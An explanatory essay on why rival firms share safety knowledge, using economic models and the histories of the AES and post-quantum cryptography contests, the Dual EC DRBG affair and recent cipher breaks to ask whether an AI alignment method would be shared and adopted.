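# How competitors share safety knowledge in aviation, cryptography and software security, and what could carry over to AI

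## Why a competitor would share what it knows about safety

Firms that compete for the same customers sometimes help each other avoid disasters. Airlines pool records of near misses, software companies report weaknesses in each other's products, and cryptographers, who design the codes that keep data secret, publish their best work and invite rivals to break it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also share some of what they know. The hard case would be a very valuable discovery, such as a reliable method of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If one of these companies found such a method, would it share it with its rivals, and would they use it?

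In 2018 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, cites the promise as one way to keep competitors from cutting corners on safety. Such promises are rare, and the economics of knowledge partly explains why.

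### Three kinds of safety knowledge

Safety knowledge is anything a firm knows that would help others avoid harm. It includes design knowledge, which is a method or device that makes a system safer; flaw reports, which describe a weakness in a specific product or design; and operating data, which are records of how systems behave in use, including near misses and incidents. Aviation, cryptography and software security all have examples of each kind.

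| | Cryptography | Software security | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design knowledge | A cipher that any company may build into its products | A system that detects intruders on a network | A cockpit device that warns of rising ground ahead |
| Flaw report | An attack that recovers a cipher's key faster than trying every key | A private message to a browser's maker about a bug that lets a web page take over the computer | A notice that a certain valve sticks on one model of aircraft |
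| Operating data | Scans of the internet that count the servers still using weak keys | Logs of successful and failed break-ins | Flight recordings and pilots' reports of near misses |

The same organization may handle more than one kind of safety knowledge. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) describes industry groups that ask their members for records of attempted break-ins, successful or not, and for the methods that stopped them. The records took no research to produce, but a member may hesitate to share them because they could be embarrassing. It may hesitate to share a new defense because rivals would save the expense of the research behind it. Sharing a report of a flaw can also help criminals exploit it before the maker repairs the product.

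A safety breakthrough, in the sense that matters for AI, is new design knowledge that sharply lowers a risk common to all competitors.

### Cheap to copy, hard to sell

A firm can tell a rival how to build a safer system at very little cost and still use the knowledge itself. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that society therefore does best if everyone can use a piece of knowledge for no more than the cost of passing it on, but that a firm that expects to give its findings away has no commercial reason to pay for the research. If it keeps them secret or charges for them, it earns a return, but fewer people benefit. Secrecy is also incomplete, because a product that uses a method reveals part of it and employees take what they know to their next job. Selling the knowledge is difficult too, because a buyer cannot tell what it is worth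 until the firm reveals it, and the buyer then has it without paying.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar weakness in a model of the AI supply chain, where one company provides a large language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider may spend too little on safety because others collect part of the benefit, while competition generally pushes the downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. Underspending by the provider would be discouraging because the company that trains the model is best placed to make a breakthrough in alignment.

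Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot easily keep anyone out. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) sorts such goods by how individual contributions combine. Ordinarily, the amount everyone enjoys is the sum of the contributions. Under the weakest-link rule it is the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain, and under the best-shot rule it is the largest. The Richmond Fed gives asteroid defense as an example of a best-shot good, because one successful interception protects the whole planet and the second-best rocket adds no protection.

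Hirshleifer showed that voluntary effort falls further short of the ideal under the best-shot rule than when contributions are added together, because everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to make the effort. The theory predicts the most free riding (enjoying a good without contributing to it) for best-shot goods, and later experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed it.

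Safety discoveries look like best shots. AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the future of AI, used a similar classification from the economist Scott Barrett and classed the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent AI, considered on its own, as a best shot. It was more hopeful than Hirshleifer, concluding that if governments led AI development, it would often be in some country's interest to solve the problem alone, provided a race didn't prevent it. The two views are compatible, because a developer may well find it worthwhile to look for an alignment method for its own use and still spend far less on it than all developers together would want.

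The method, however good, protects everyone only after its finder releases it and the other laboratories use it in their products. If a disaster at any one firm would hurt them all, the industry is about as safe as its least careful member, which is Hirshleifer's weakest-link case.

### A model with two firms

Take two competitors, A and B, and suppose A has found a method that would make B's systems safer. Let *d* be the fall in the chance of a disaster at B if B uses the method. Let *L* be the loss that such a disaster would cause A, and *G* the advantage A gives up by letting B have the method. A gains by sharing if

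*d* × *L* > *G*

B then has its own decision. Let *M* be the loss that B would suffer from its own disaster and *K* the cost of adopting the method, which includes money, engineers' time and any delay to the product. B gains by adopting if

*d* × *M* > *K*

In an invented example, B has a 4 percent chance of a disaster in the coming year, and the method would cut that to 1 percent, so *d* is 0.03. A disaster at B would cost A $10 billion, because frightened customers would leave both firms, and governments would impose new rules on both. B's use of the method is therefore worth $300 million to A. Sharing it would cost A $200 million in lost business, so A comes out $100 million ahead and shares it. B would lose $30 billion in a disaster, so the lower risk is worth $900 million to B. Adopting the method would cost B $400 million, so B adopts it.

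If *L* is $5 billion instead of $10 billion and everything else stays the same, the benefit to A falls to $150 million. That is less than the $200 million it would give up, so A keeps the method to itself. A gains from sharing only if *L* is above about $6.7 billion. Even at $5 billion, the two firms together would be better off if B had the method, because B would gain $500 million, plus any business it wins from A, and A would need only a little over $50 million to make up its loss.

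B cannot easily buy the method, because B cannot judge the price without first seeing it, a problem known as Arrow's paradox. Deals between rivals can also look like collusion, and Lawfare reports that AI developers fear cooperation on safety will draw antitrust scrutiny.

*L* has to be measured, and it may not be positive. Stock prices after air crashes give some idea of its size. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found that a crash hurt other airlines through spillover but also helped them when passengers switched, and that this gain was larger the more their markets overlapped with those of the airline that had crashed. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals' shares fell after large disasters and rose after crashes with few deaths. Accidents also affected rivals in the chemical industry. *Self-Regulation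 vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that after the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, each later accident hurt the share prices of firms with related operations, whoever was at fault.

If AI is like this, developers have more reason to share methods that prevent catastrophes than methods that prevent ordinary embarrassments, such as a chatbot insulting its users. When a rival has that kind of failure, they gain customers.

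Even a very large *L* may not be enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the extreme case, in which a catastrophe at one laboratory destroys what every laboratory stands to gain. The laboratories still race, because each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds and each wants to arrive first. In an illustrative calibration, three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. The contest to be first accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and for 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. (Both figures are averages over the order in which the two motives are removed.) Gan holds safety effort fixed and studies speed, so these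 figures do not measure willingness to share, but they suggest that *G* can be enormous when the prize is leadership of the whole industry.

In calmer markets *G* may be close to nothing. *Airline Safety* (1979), a comparison of fatal accidents at 58 major airlines, found that the differences among the 18 principal US domestic carriers were smaller than chance alone would produce. An American airline that gave away a safety method was hardly giving away a selling point. (Among international airlines the differences were large and real.)

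AI methods have an extra difficulty, because many of them also make a model more capable. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises the possibility that a rival takes the boost in capability and never applies the method to safety at all. A would then pay *G* and get nothing back. To allow for this, multiply the left side of A's condition by *q*, A's estimate of the chance that B will really adopt the method:

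*q* × *d* × *L* > *G*

With the original numbers, A should share only if it thinks that chance is better than two in three.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2004), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, conclude that sharing is worth more to firms whose products are close substitutes, and so to firms that compete more directly. In their model, sharing raises demand for both firms' products and reduces price competition between them, and when one firm shares more, the other does too. These benefits depend largely on whether customers notice better security and pay for it. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of advanced AI can judge how safe it is. If they are right, this incentive to share is weaker for AI companies than for firewall vendors.

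The model so far covers a single disclosure with nothing given in return. Rivals that deal with each other for years can also trade information, but then each is tempted to cheat. Gordon and colleagues analyze two firms that share what they learn from their spending on computer security. Sharing lets each firm reach any level of security more cheaply. But each does even better if it takes the other's information and holds back its own, so without some further incentive both invest too little in security. They leave out the most obvious obstacle, that a firm may profit when its rival suffers a breach, in order to study subtler ones.

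Askell and colleagues treat responsible AI development as the same kind of game. Each company estimates how likely the other is to cooperate, then compares its expected payoffs from cooperating and defecting. Cooperation becomes more likely as trust grows, as the companies stand to gain more if both cooperate and lose more if both defect, and as each stands to lose less by cooperating alone and gain less by defecting alone. Repetition helps, since a company that defects now can expect retaliation later.

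Sharing a safety method does not ensure that other companies will adopt it. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may give too little weight to the worst accidents because it cannot lose more than it owns. In the example, B would count only its own loss of $30 billion, even if its disaster cost the public ten times as much. *K* can also be too high. *On closed-door AI safety research* considers a laboratory that discovers a control technique and then judges it too expensive even for its own products. But sometimes *K* is negative, and no one has to press a company to adopt the method. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, and it also made models more helpful to their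 users.

### What real arrangements add

Lasting arrangements seldom depend on *d* × *L* alone. Reputation can be another reason to share. A team whose cipher survives public attack gains standing among its peers, and Delaney and colleagues expect that developers with a good name for safety will find it easier to attract talented staff and customers. Reputation can also discourage sharing. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting security problems, of passing its reports to third parties, including potential competitors, and cut ties with the center. Gal-Or and Ghose model the risk of such leaks as a cost to the firm that shares.

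Protection from punishment matters most for operating data, because a near-miss report often records somebody's mistake. A pilot who expects to lose a license over a report will not file one. Legal risk similarly discourages companies from sharing information about cyberattacks on them, as does the fear that sales or the share price will fall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*.

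A company may also share safety knowledge to win sales, where buyers insist on a design that outsiders have tested. A legal duty acts more directly, because companies that refuse a required safety measure face penalties. Voluntary commitments lack that force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and accepted four layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties.

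The last addition is the threat of publication, which puts pressure on the firm that receives a flaw report. If the finder will publish on a known date, attackers will soon know what the firm knows, and delay becomes dangerous. This threat doesn't help spread a breakthrough, because only the owner of a valuable new method would fear its publication.

Since an incentive that moves one kind of knowledge may do nothing for another, four questions are worth putting to every case:

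1. What do the firms share? A pool of incident records may run well for decades without containing a single new design.
2. Why does the holder give it? The motive may be fear of a common disaster, or it may be fame, sales, immunity or the law.
3. Why do rivals adopt it? Publication puts a method within reach, and a competitor can still decide that it costs too much.
4. What can the arrangement not carry? Some knowledge is too valuable to the firm that holds it, too incriminating, or too useful to an attacker.

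## The AES contest, 1997 to 2001

Between 1997 and 2001, fifteen teams of cryptographers submitted new cipher designs to the US government, asked for no payment, and attacked one another's entries in public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that sets American technical standards, picked one design and named it the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Competing companies around the world now build it into their products.

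AES is a block cipher, which scrambles data in pieces of a fixed size. It uses a secret key to turn each block of 128 bits (ones and zeros) into another that looks random, and anyone with the same key can reverse the process. Most block ciphers repeat a fairly simple transformation, called a round, and mix in fresh key material each time. The method can be public as long as the key is secret. An attacker can always try every key, so a good cipher must have too many keys for that to be practical, and no shortcut. Nobody knows how to prove that a practical block cipher has no shortcut, so the best available evidence is that capable people have looked for one and failed. This search is called cryptanalysis.

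### The standard that AES replaced

NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977. IBM designed it with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and intercepts those of others. In *The AES Project*, Berson (2020) writes that the NSA helped change the cipher's substitution tables and shorten its key. The designers kept their reasons for the tables secret, and some outsiders suspected a trap door.

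They were right to be suspicious about the key. Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic competitions*, quotes an internal NSA history that became public in stages from 2008. NSA officials had debated whether a standard could be strong enough to stop everything except a massive search through the keys, yet weak enough for some very expensive attack to succeed. They tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. The NSA's work on the tables, however, had made the cipher stronger.

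DES also came out of a public call for proposals, and Bernstein counts it as the first cryptographic competition. But the open call did little for trust, because the important decisions happened in private. The NSA worked on the design with IBM before IBM submitted it, and outsiders had no rival finalists to compare it with.

By the late 1990s the 56-bit DES key was plainly too short. In 1997 volunteers with thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 found one in 56 hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a machine that could find a 56-bit key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to find a 128-bit key.

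The government had already offered a replacement in 1993. SKIPJACK was a classified cipher inside a tamper-resistant chip, with a key-recovery scheme that let government agents obtain the keys if they had a court order. Smid, the NIST official responsible for AES, describes what followed in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021). Five outside experts examined the secret cipher and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but they persuaded few people. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the key-recovery scheme. American companies also feared that foreigners would not buy products that the US government could unlock. NIST concluded that outsiders would have to help design and judge the next cipher for anyone to trust it.

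### From 21 packages to one cipher

NIST announced its plan on January 2, 1997, and held a workshop on the requirements that April. Few academic cryptographers came, so NIST scheduled its later meetings alongside conferences they already attended. The workshop agreed on key sizes of 128 and 256 bits, which spared NIST another argument about whether the government had chosen a short key on purpose. The formal call, issued on September 12, added a third key size of 192 bits. Each team had until June 15, 1998, to send a full specification, working code and its own analysis of known attacks.

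The winning cipher had to be free for anyone to use. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) explains that entrants had to list any patents they knew their cipher might infringe, and agree in writing to waive royalties on them if the cipher won. NIST also warned that it might use antitrust law against anyone who hid a patent and later enforced it against users of AES. The threat of antitrust action, which can keep competitors from cooperating, here protected what they had agreed to share.

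NIST received 21 packages, of which 15 were complete, from twelve countries. The entrants included IBM, Deutsche Telekom and Japan's Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, as well as small groups of academics. The NSA was advising NIST on the entries, and a victory for its own cipher would have looked rigged, so it did not enter, although some of its staff badly wanted to.

About 200 people attended the first conference, in Ventura, California, in August 1998. By Berson's account, Richard Schroeppel, who had entered his own cipher, HPC, broke Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA while its team was still presenting it. Cryptographers submitted 28 papers on the candidates before the second conference, in Rome in March 1999. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on five of the fifteen candidates, including MAGENTA and HPC. Some of these attacks were far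 from practical. The one on LOKI97 needed about 2<sup>56</sup> blocks of known text, or roughly a billion gigabytes, but it still took far less work than trying every 128-bit key. The five ciphers were also among the slowest, so NIST had little reason to keep them.

In August 1999 NIST named five finalists, the same five that had ranked highest in an informal poll of the audience in Rome. Cryptanalysts tested the finalists by attacking versions with some of the rounds removed. The gap between the number of rounds they could break and the full number gives a rough idea of the security margin.

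| Finalist | Team | Most rounds attacked by 2000 | NIST's view of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | IBM | 11 of 16 core rounds, without the outer layers | High |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories | 15 of 20 | Adequate |
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen (Proton World International) and Vincent Rijmen (Katholieke Universiteit Leuven) | 7 of 10 with a 128-bit key | Adequate |
| Serpent | Ross Anderson (Cambridge), Eli Biham (Technion) and Lars Knudsen (University of California San Diego) | 9 of 32 | High |
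| Twofish | Bruce Schneier, John Kelsey and Niels Ferguson (Counterpane Internet Security), Doug Whiting (Hi/fn), David Wagner (University of California Berkeley) and Chris Hall (Princeton) | 6 of 16 | High |

At the last conference, in New York in April 2000, a member of each finalist team said which cipher he would favor other than his own. Rijmen named RC6. The other four named Rijndael, provided it had at least 18 rounds. Most of the audience wanted a single winner, because vendors expected to have to build every approved cipher into their products.

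NIST announced on October 2, 2000, that it had chosen Rijndael, without adding rounds. Nechvatal and colleagues wrote that any of the five finalists would have been adequate, and that Rijndael was the best because it ran well on almost everything, from large processors to smart cards with very little memory. Some Europeans had expected NIST to favor IBM. Berson remembers that the choice of a cipher by two young Belgians caused surprise but no suspicion. NIST announced its approval of the final standard on December 6, 2001.

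Vendors adopted AES quickly. NIST's testing program approved the first product within four months and more than 5,770 by the time of Smid's article, compared with fewer than 700 for DES in three decades. AES became the preferred cipher for Wi-Fi and a required part of TLS 1.2, a version of the protocol that secures web traffic. A study that NIST sponsored in 2018 estimated the net economic benefit at $250 billion, but that figure extrapolates from 169 survey responses to whole industries. The 74 organizations that gave usable numbers accounted for about $845 million.

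### Why teams entered and companies adopted the winner

NIST had no money to pay for outside research. It could offer only "fame, honor, and published papers", in Smid's words, and its staff weren't sure this would be enough. Berson thinks the entrants took part for the fun of competing and for the standing a win would bring them and their employers. Rijndael's designers did go on to receive academic promotions, further prizes and senior roles in security companies.

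The entrants also gave up relatively little. The royalty waiver took effect only for the winner, and a secret cipher was hard to sell after SKIPJACK. Customers had learned to trust ciphers that outsiders had tried and failed to break, and outsiders could try only if the designers published them. A cipher is therefore worth very little until its designer reveals it, whereas in most industries a firm lowers the price of its knowledge by revealing it.

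The contest produced flaw reports as well as designs, because it also rewarded attacks. A team that broke a rival's cipher removed a competitor and got a paper out of it. Nobody was using the candidates yet, so cryptanalysts could publish an attack the day they found it without putting anyone in danger.

Companies adopted the winner largely because encryption has to work between products. A phone and a wireless router must use the same cipher to communicate, so each company that adopts AES gives the next one more reason to adopt it. AES was also free and fast, which kept the cost of adoption (*K* in the two-firm model) low. Legal compulsion mattered less, because NIST could not force anyone to use its standards, and for many years even federal agencies could waive them. But using an approved cipher helped a company show that it had taken proper care of its data. In 2003 the NSA also allowed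 AES to protect classified information, a strong endorsement from an agency expert in breaking ciphers.

Compatibility would not help an alignment method in this way, because a developer's model works just as well if its rivals train theirs differently. The method would also be harder to test in a contest, because showing that it fails might require access to a frontier model and the means to retrain it, while an attacker of Rijndael needed only a specification and a computer.

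### Dual EC DRBG

In 2006 NIST published a set of approved random-number generators that it had chosen without a contest. One of them, Dual EC DRBG, became an embarrassment. Computers use such generators to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the output can read messages encrypted with those keys, however good the cipher is.

Dual EC DRBG uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. At each step the generator multiplies *Q* by a secret number to get its output, and multiplies *P* by the same secret number to get the next secret. Suppose whoever supplied the points picked a number *e* and set *P* = *eQ*. That person could multiply an output by *e* to get the next secret, and then predict every later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but this leaves the attacker only about 65,000 possibilities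 to try. Nobody else could feasibly work out *e* from the two points.

The points came from the NSA. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out publicly that such a number could exist. Ferguson had been a member of the Twofish team. They did not claim that the NSA had the number, and nobody has proved that it did. In September 2013, however, leaked budget documents described a $250 million-a-year NSA project to make commercial products exploitable and to influence technical standards. NIST dropped the generator from its recommendations in 2014.

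NIST's outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, reviewed the affair that year. It reported that procedural weaknesses had let the generator into the standard, and said it "strongly encourages standard development through open competitions, where appropriate."

The AES contest suggests why a competition might have helped. Its entrants expected people to suspect hidden trap doors and prepared answers. Serpent's designers derived their substitution tables from those of DES by a fixed procedure. Rijndael's designers published the formula behind their table and said the table could be replaced if anyone distrusted it. A team that offered two unexplained points would have faced fourteen rivals with good reason to ask where the points came from. A contest still doesn't guarantee a design free of trap doors, because, as Bernstein notes, the NSA could secretly hire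 consultants to enter one.

### What contests reward

Bernstein designs ciphers, and he has entered contests and organized one. He thinks contests have failed less often than other ways of choosing ciphers but create risks of their own.

One problem is that speed counts for too much. NIST called security its most important criterion and rated Serpent's security margin above Rijndael's, but it chose Rijndael. Its only complaints about Serpent concerned performance, and programmers were still making both ciphers much faster. On one common processor, an early comparison gave 1,276 cycles per block for Rijndael and 1,800 for Serpent, and better programs cut these to 320 and 800. NIST left some of the fastest Serpent programs out of its tables because finding them had taken 1,000 hours of computer search, which is very little for a cipher that the whole world would use. Other designers noticed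 what had happened to Serpent, and Bernstein says it was why he limited the number of rounds in a later cipher of his own.

Nechvatal and colleagues had already given NIST's reasons. They argued that the security margin is hard to measure because a round does more work in some ciphers than in others, and because a simple cipher attracts more attacks and so looks weaker. The attack on seven rounds of Rijndael needed nearly every possible pair of plain and encrypted blocks. Adding rounds would have meant repeating much of the performance testing, commenters disagreed about how many to add, and Rijndael's designers considered the margin sufficient. Slow ciphers also make people less safe, as Bernstein accepts, because people leave them switched off. From 2015 Google required Android devices to encrypt their storage but exempted those on which AES ran too slowly, and it did not have a faster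 cipher for them until 2019.

In the two decades after NIST chose Rijndael, nobody published a practical attack on the mathematics of the full cipher.

That is only one contest, though, and a cipher may be weak for years before anyone notices. Suppose that a contest lasts three years and picks at random from the entries that are still unbroken. Let *a* be the share of all designs that someone breaks within three years, and *b* the share that someone breaks eventually. The chance that the winner is breakable is then

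(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

Bernstein gives an invented example in which cryptanalysts break 100 of 1,000 designs in the first three years and 10 more over the next twelve. The winner then has at least a 1.1 percent chance of being breakable, which is an enormous risk when cryptographers worry about odds of one in billions. The risk is even higher if fast designs break more often than slow ones and the contest picks the fastest survivor. He admits that nobody has collected the data to check, and that the reverse could be true.

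More time and more analysts would lower the risk, but both are scarce. A contest attracts experts and also creates new designs for them to examine. European cryptographers told NIST that people had put very limited effort into the five finalists, compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES. NIST closed comments nine months after it named the finalists and announced the winner less than five months later. Later contests gave cryptanalysts more time, but some favored entries were still broken.

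The AES contest did miss one serious weakness, in the way programs run the cipher. Fast software for Rijndael looks up values in a table, at positions that depend on the key. A processor fetches recently used parts of a table faster than the rest, so an attacker who measures the delays can learn about the key. Extra rounds don't prevent this. Nechvatal and colleagues wrongly classed table lookups as "not vulnerable to timing attacks." NIST's team had correctly cautioned that such attacks depend on how programmers implement a cipher, but the contest rewarded fast software, and the tables made Rijndael's software fast. Many newer processors have built-in AES instructions that avoid the tables, but Bernstein reports that the leaks still cause trouble.

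His most uncomfortable charge is that publication, the reward that made the contest possible, also gives academic cryptographers a reason to dismiss large security margins as overkill. They build their careers on publishing, and a broken cipher gives them something to publish. If every entry needed twice as many rounds as it seemed to require, there would be fewer breaks and fewer papers. The panel in New York is some evidence against him, since four of the five teams asked for almost twice as many rounds in Rijndael. But Rijndael was their rival, and the extra rounds would have slowed it down. Cryptographers in general were satisfied enough with the contest to want more. According to NIST's *The Cornerstone of Cybersecurity*, they urged the agency to hold another after researchers weakened a different standard in 2005.

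## The contest for quantum-resistant cryptography and AI-found attacks

NIST held another contest from 2007 to 2012, for a hash function (a method of condensing a file into a short fingerprint). The contest it opened in 2016 has been larger and slower, because the winners have to replace the public-key cryptography that nearly every secure connection on the internet depends on.

AES works only if both sides already hold the same key. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a key over an open line. It also provides digital signatures, which show that a message or software update came from its stated sender. RSA, the oldest system in wide use, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number and relies on the difficulty of recovering that number from the result. In 1994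 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer would solve both problems quickly. AES is in much less danger, because the best general quantum search still needs about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, which leaves 256-bit keys with a wide safety margin.

Nobody has built a quantum computer of that size. But adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to an NSA advisory that Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, put the resulting problem in a simple rule. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to switch to new cryptography, and *z* the years until someone can break the old kind. There is cause to worry if

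*x* + *y* > *z*

A hospital that must protect its records for 15 years and needs 5 years to switch to quantum-resistant cryptography is already late if a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 12 years away.

### From 82 packages to three standards

NIST issued its formal call in December 2016 and gave teams until November 30, 2017, to submit signature schemes and key-encapsulation mechanisms, which let one computer send another a new secret key.

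| Date | Stage | Encryption and key exchange | Signatures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Packages received | 59 | 23 | 82 |
| December 2017 | Complete entries | 49 | 20 | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round, finalists | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| July 2020 | Third round, alternates | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| July 2022 | Winners | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The winners were Kyber for key exchange and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. On August 13, 2024, NIST published standards for three of them under new names: ML-KEM (Kyber), ML-DSA (Dilithium) and SLH-DSA (SPHINCS+). Falcon's standard was still unfinished in late November 2026. NIST also kept four other key-exchange designs for a fourth round and in March 2025 chose one of them, HQC, as a backup for Kyber.

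All the winners except SPHINCS+ rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A Kyber public key amounts to a long list of linear equations about some secret numbers, with a small random error added to each answer. Anyone could find the secret numbers with school algebra if there were no errors, but with the errors, the best known methods would take far longer than any attacker has. To save space, the designers derive batches of equations from a single one by a fixed pattern, so cryptographers call the lattice "structured". The pattern might also help an attacker, but it makes keys much smaller. The smallest ML-KEM public key takes 800 bytes, while FrodoKEM, an entry that avoided structure, needs 9,616 for about the same strength.

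NIST wanted to depend less on one family of mathematical problems, so in September 2022 it called for more signature schemes, preferably ones that did not use structured lattices. It received 50 submissions by June 2023, accepted 40 as complete, and kept 14 in October 2024.

Companies began to adopt Kyber, the winning key-exchange scheme, before the standard was final. Google turned on a version of it for desktop users of its Chrome browser in early 2024, and in October 2025 Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported that post-quantum encryption protected more than half of the human traffic it handled. As with AES, a browser and a server must use the same method, so a few large companies could switch much of the web at once. Governments are pressing the rest to switch, with deadlines that run to 2035, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s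 Door*.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow was one of the three finalists for signatures when Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* in February 2022. A Rainbow public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a forger has to solve them. The signer can solve them easily using a pattern hidden in them. Beullens found that a lucky guess reduces the search for this pattern to a much smaller set of equations that a laptop can solve. For the smallest version in the second-round submission, his program recovered the secret key in 53 hours on average.

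Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt had published Rainbow in 2005, so it had stood for 17 years. Beullens had helped design another signature entry, LUOV, which Ding had helped break.

SIKE lasted a little longer, and in July 2022 NIST advanced it to the fourth round without choosing it. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. SIKE is built on SIDH, and its secret is a route through a huge network of elliptic curves. For two people to arrive at the same curve, each has to publish where their route sends certain points, and for eleven years nobody knew how to exploit this information. Castryck and Decru combined it with a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The theorem let them test guesses about one short stretch of the route at a time, instead of having to find the whole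 route at once, as researchers had assumed an attacker must.

Their first program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core, and the largest in about 21 hours. Microsoft, whose researchers had helped design SIKE, had offered $50,000 to anyone who broke a smaller test version, which the program did in six minutes. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure.

These were successes for the contest because the attackers found the flaws, and published them straight away, while hardly anyone relied on the designs. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic-curve scheme, so an eavesdropper would have had to break both. If NIST had standardized Rainbow in its first batch and someone had found the attack ten years later, fixing it would have meant replacing the signature software in cars, bank cards and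 power stations.

Still, both designs survived several years of official review first. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Bernstein counted a design as broken if an attack brought its weakest proposed version below the strength of AES with a 128-bit key. By that standard, attackers had broken 48 percent of the 69 complete entries, some of them only in theory. Of the entries still unbroken at the end of the first round, 25 percent were broken later, but among those NIST selected for the second round, the figure was 36 percent. NIST's picks therefore did worse than a random choice from the unbroken entries would have. One possible reason, which Bernstein also gave for AES, is that contests favor fast designs with thin security margins. Another is that cryptanalysts spent more time on the entries NIST had kept, in which case the discarded designs may only look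 safer.

### The patents on Kyber

Competing companies would build Kyber into their products only if it was free to use. The contest's patent rules gave less protection than they seemed to, because each entrant's promise covered only that entrant's own design. A competitor whose entry lost could still hold a patent that might apply to the winner.

Kyber faced possible claims under two sets of patents. The French research agency CNRS and the University of Limoges held patents on work by Carlos Aguilar-Melchor and Philippe Gaborit, who also helped design HQC. Ding held the others, and he had entered his own key-exchange scheme, which NIST dropped after the first round. It is unknown whether a court would have found that Kyber infringed any of these patents, but the doubt made companies hesitate.

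NIST negotiated with the patent owners. It wrote in its July 2022 report on the third round that it might choose NTRU, an older lattice design whose patents no longer applied, instead of Kyber if it had no signed agreements by the end of the year. That November it announced two licenses that let anyone use Kyber royalty-free in the form NIST standardizes, but they do not cover altered versions.

NIST had bargaining power because the runner-up, NTRU, was nearly as good and free to use. A patent owner who held out for a high price risked being left with a patent on a scheme nobody used. A company with the only known method of making AI systems safe would not face that pressure.

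### HAWK

HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among the 14 signature schemes that NIST kept in 2024. NIST was willing to accept another lattice design because HAWK was unusually compact. A signature in HAWK's smallest version takes 555 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK's designers as an international team that included Léo Ducas and other researchers at Leiden and at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute.

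On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's AI models, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of strength doubles the work, so an attacker who would have needed 2<sup>128</sup> steps needs only about 2<sup>64</sup>. Larger keys could restore the strength, but HAWK would lose much of its advantage over the existing standards. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

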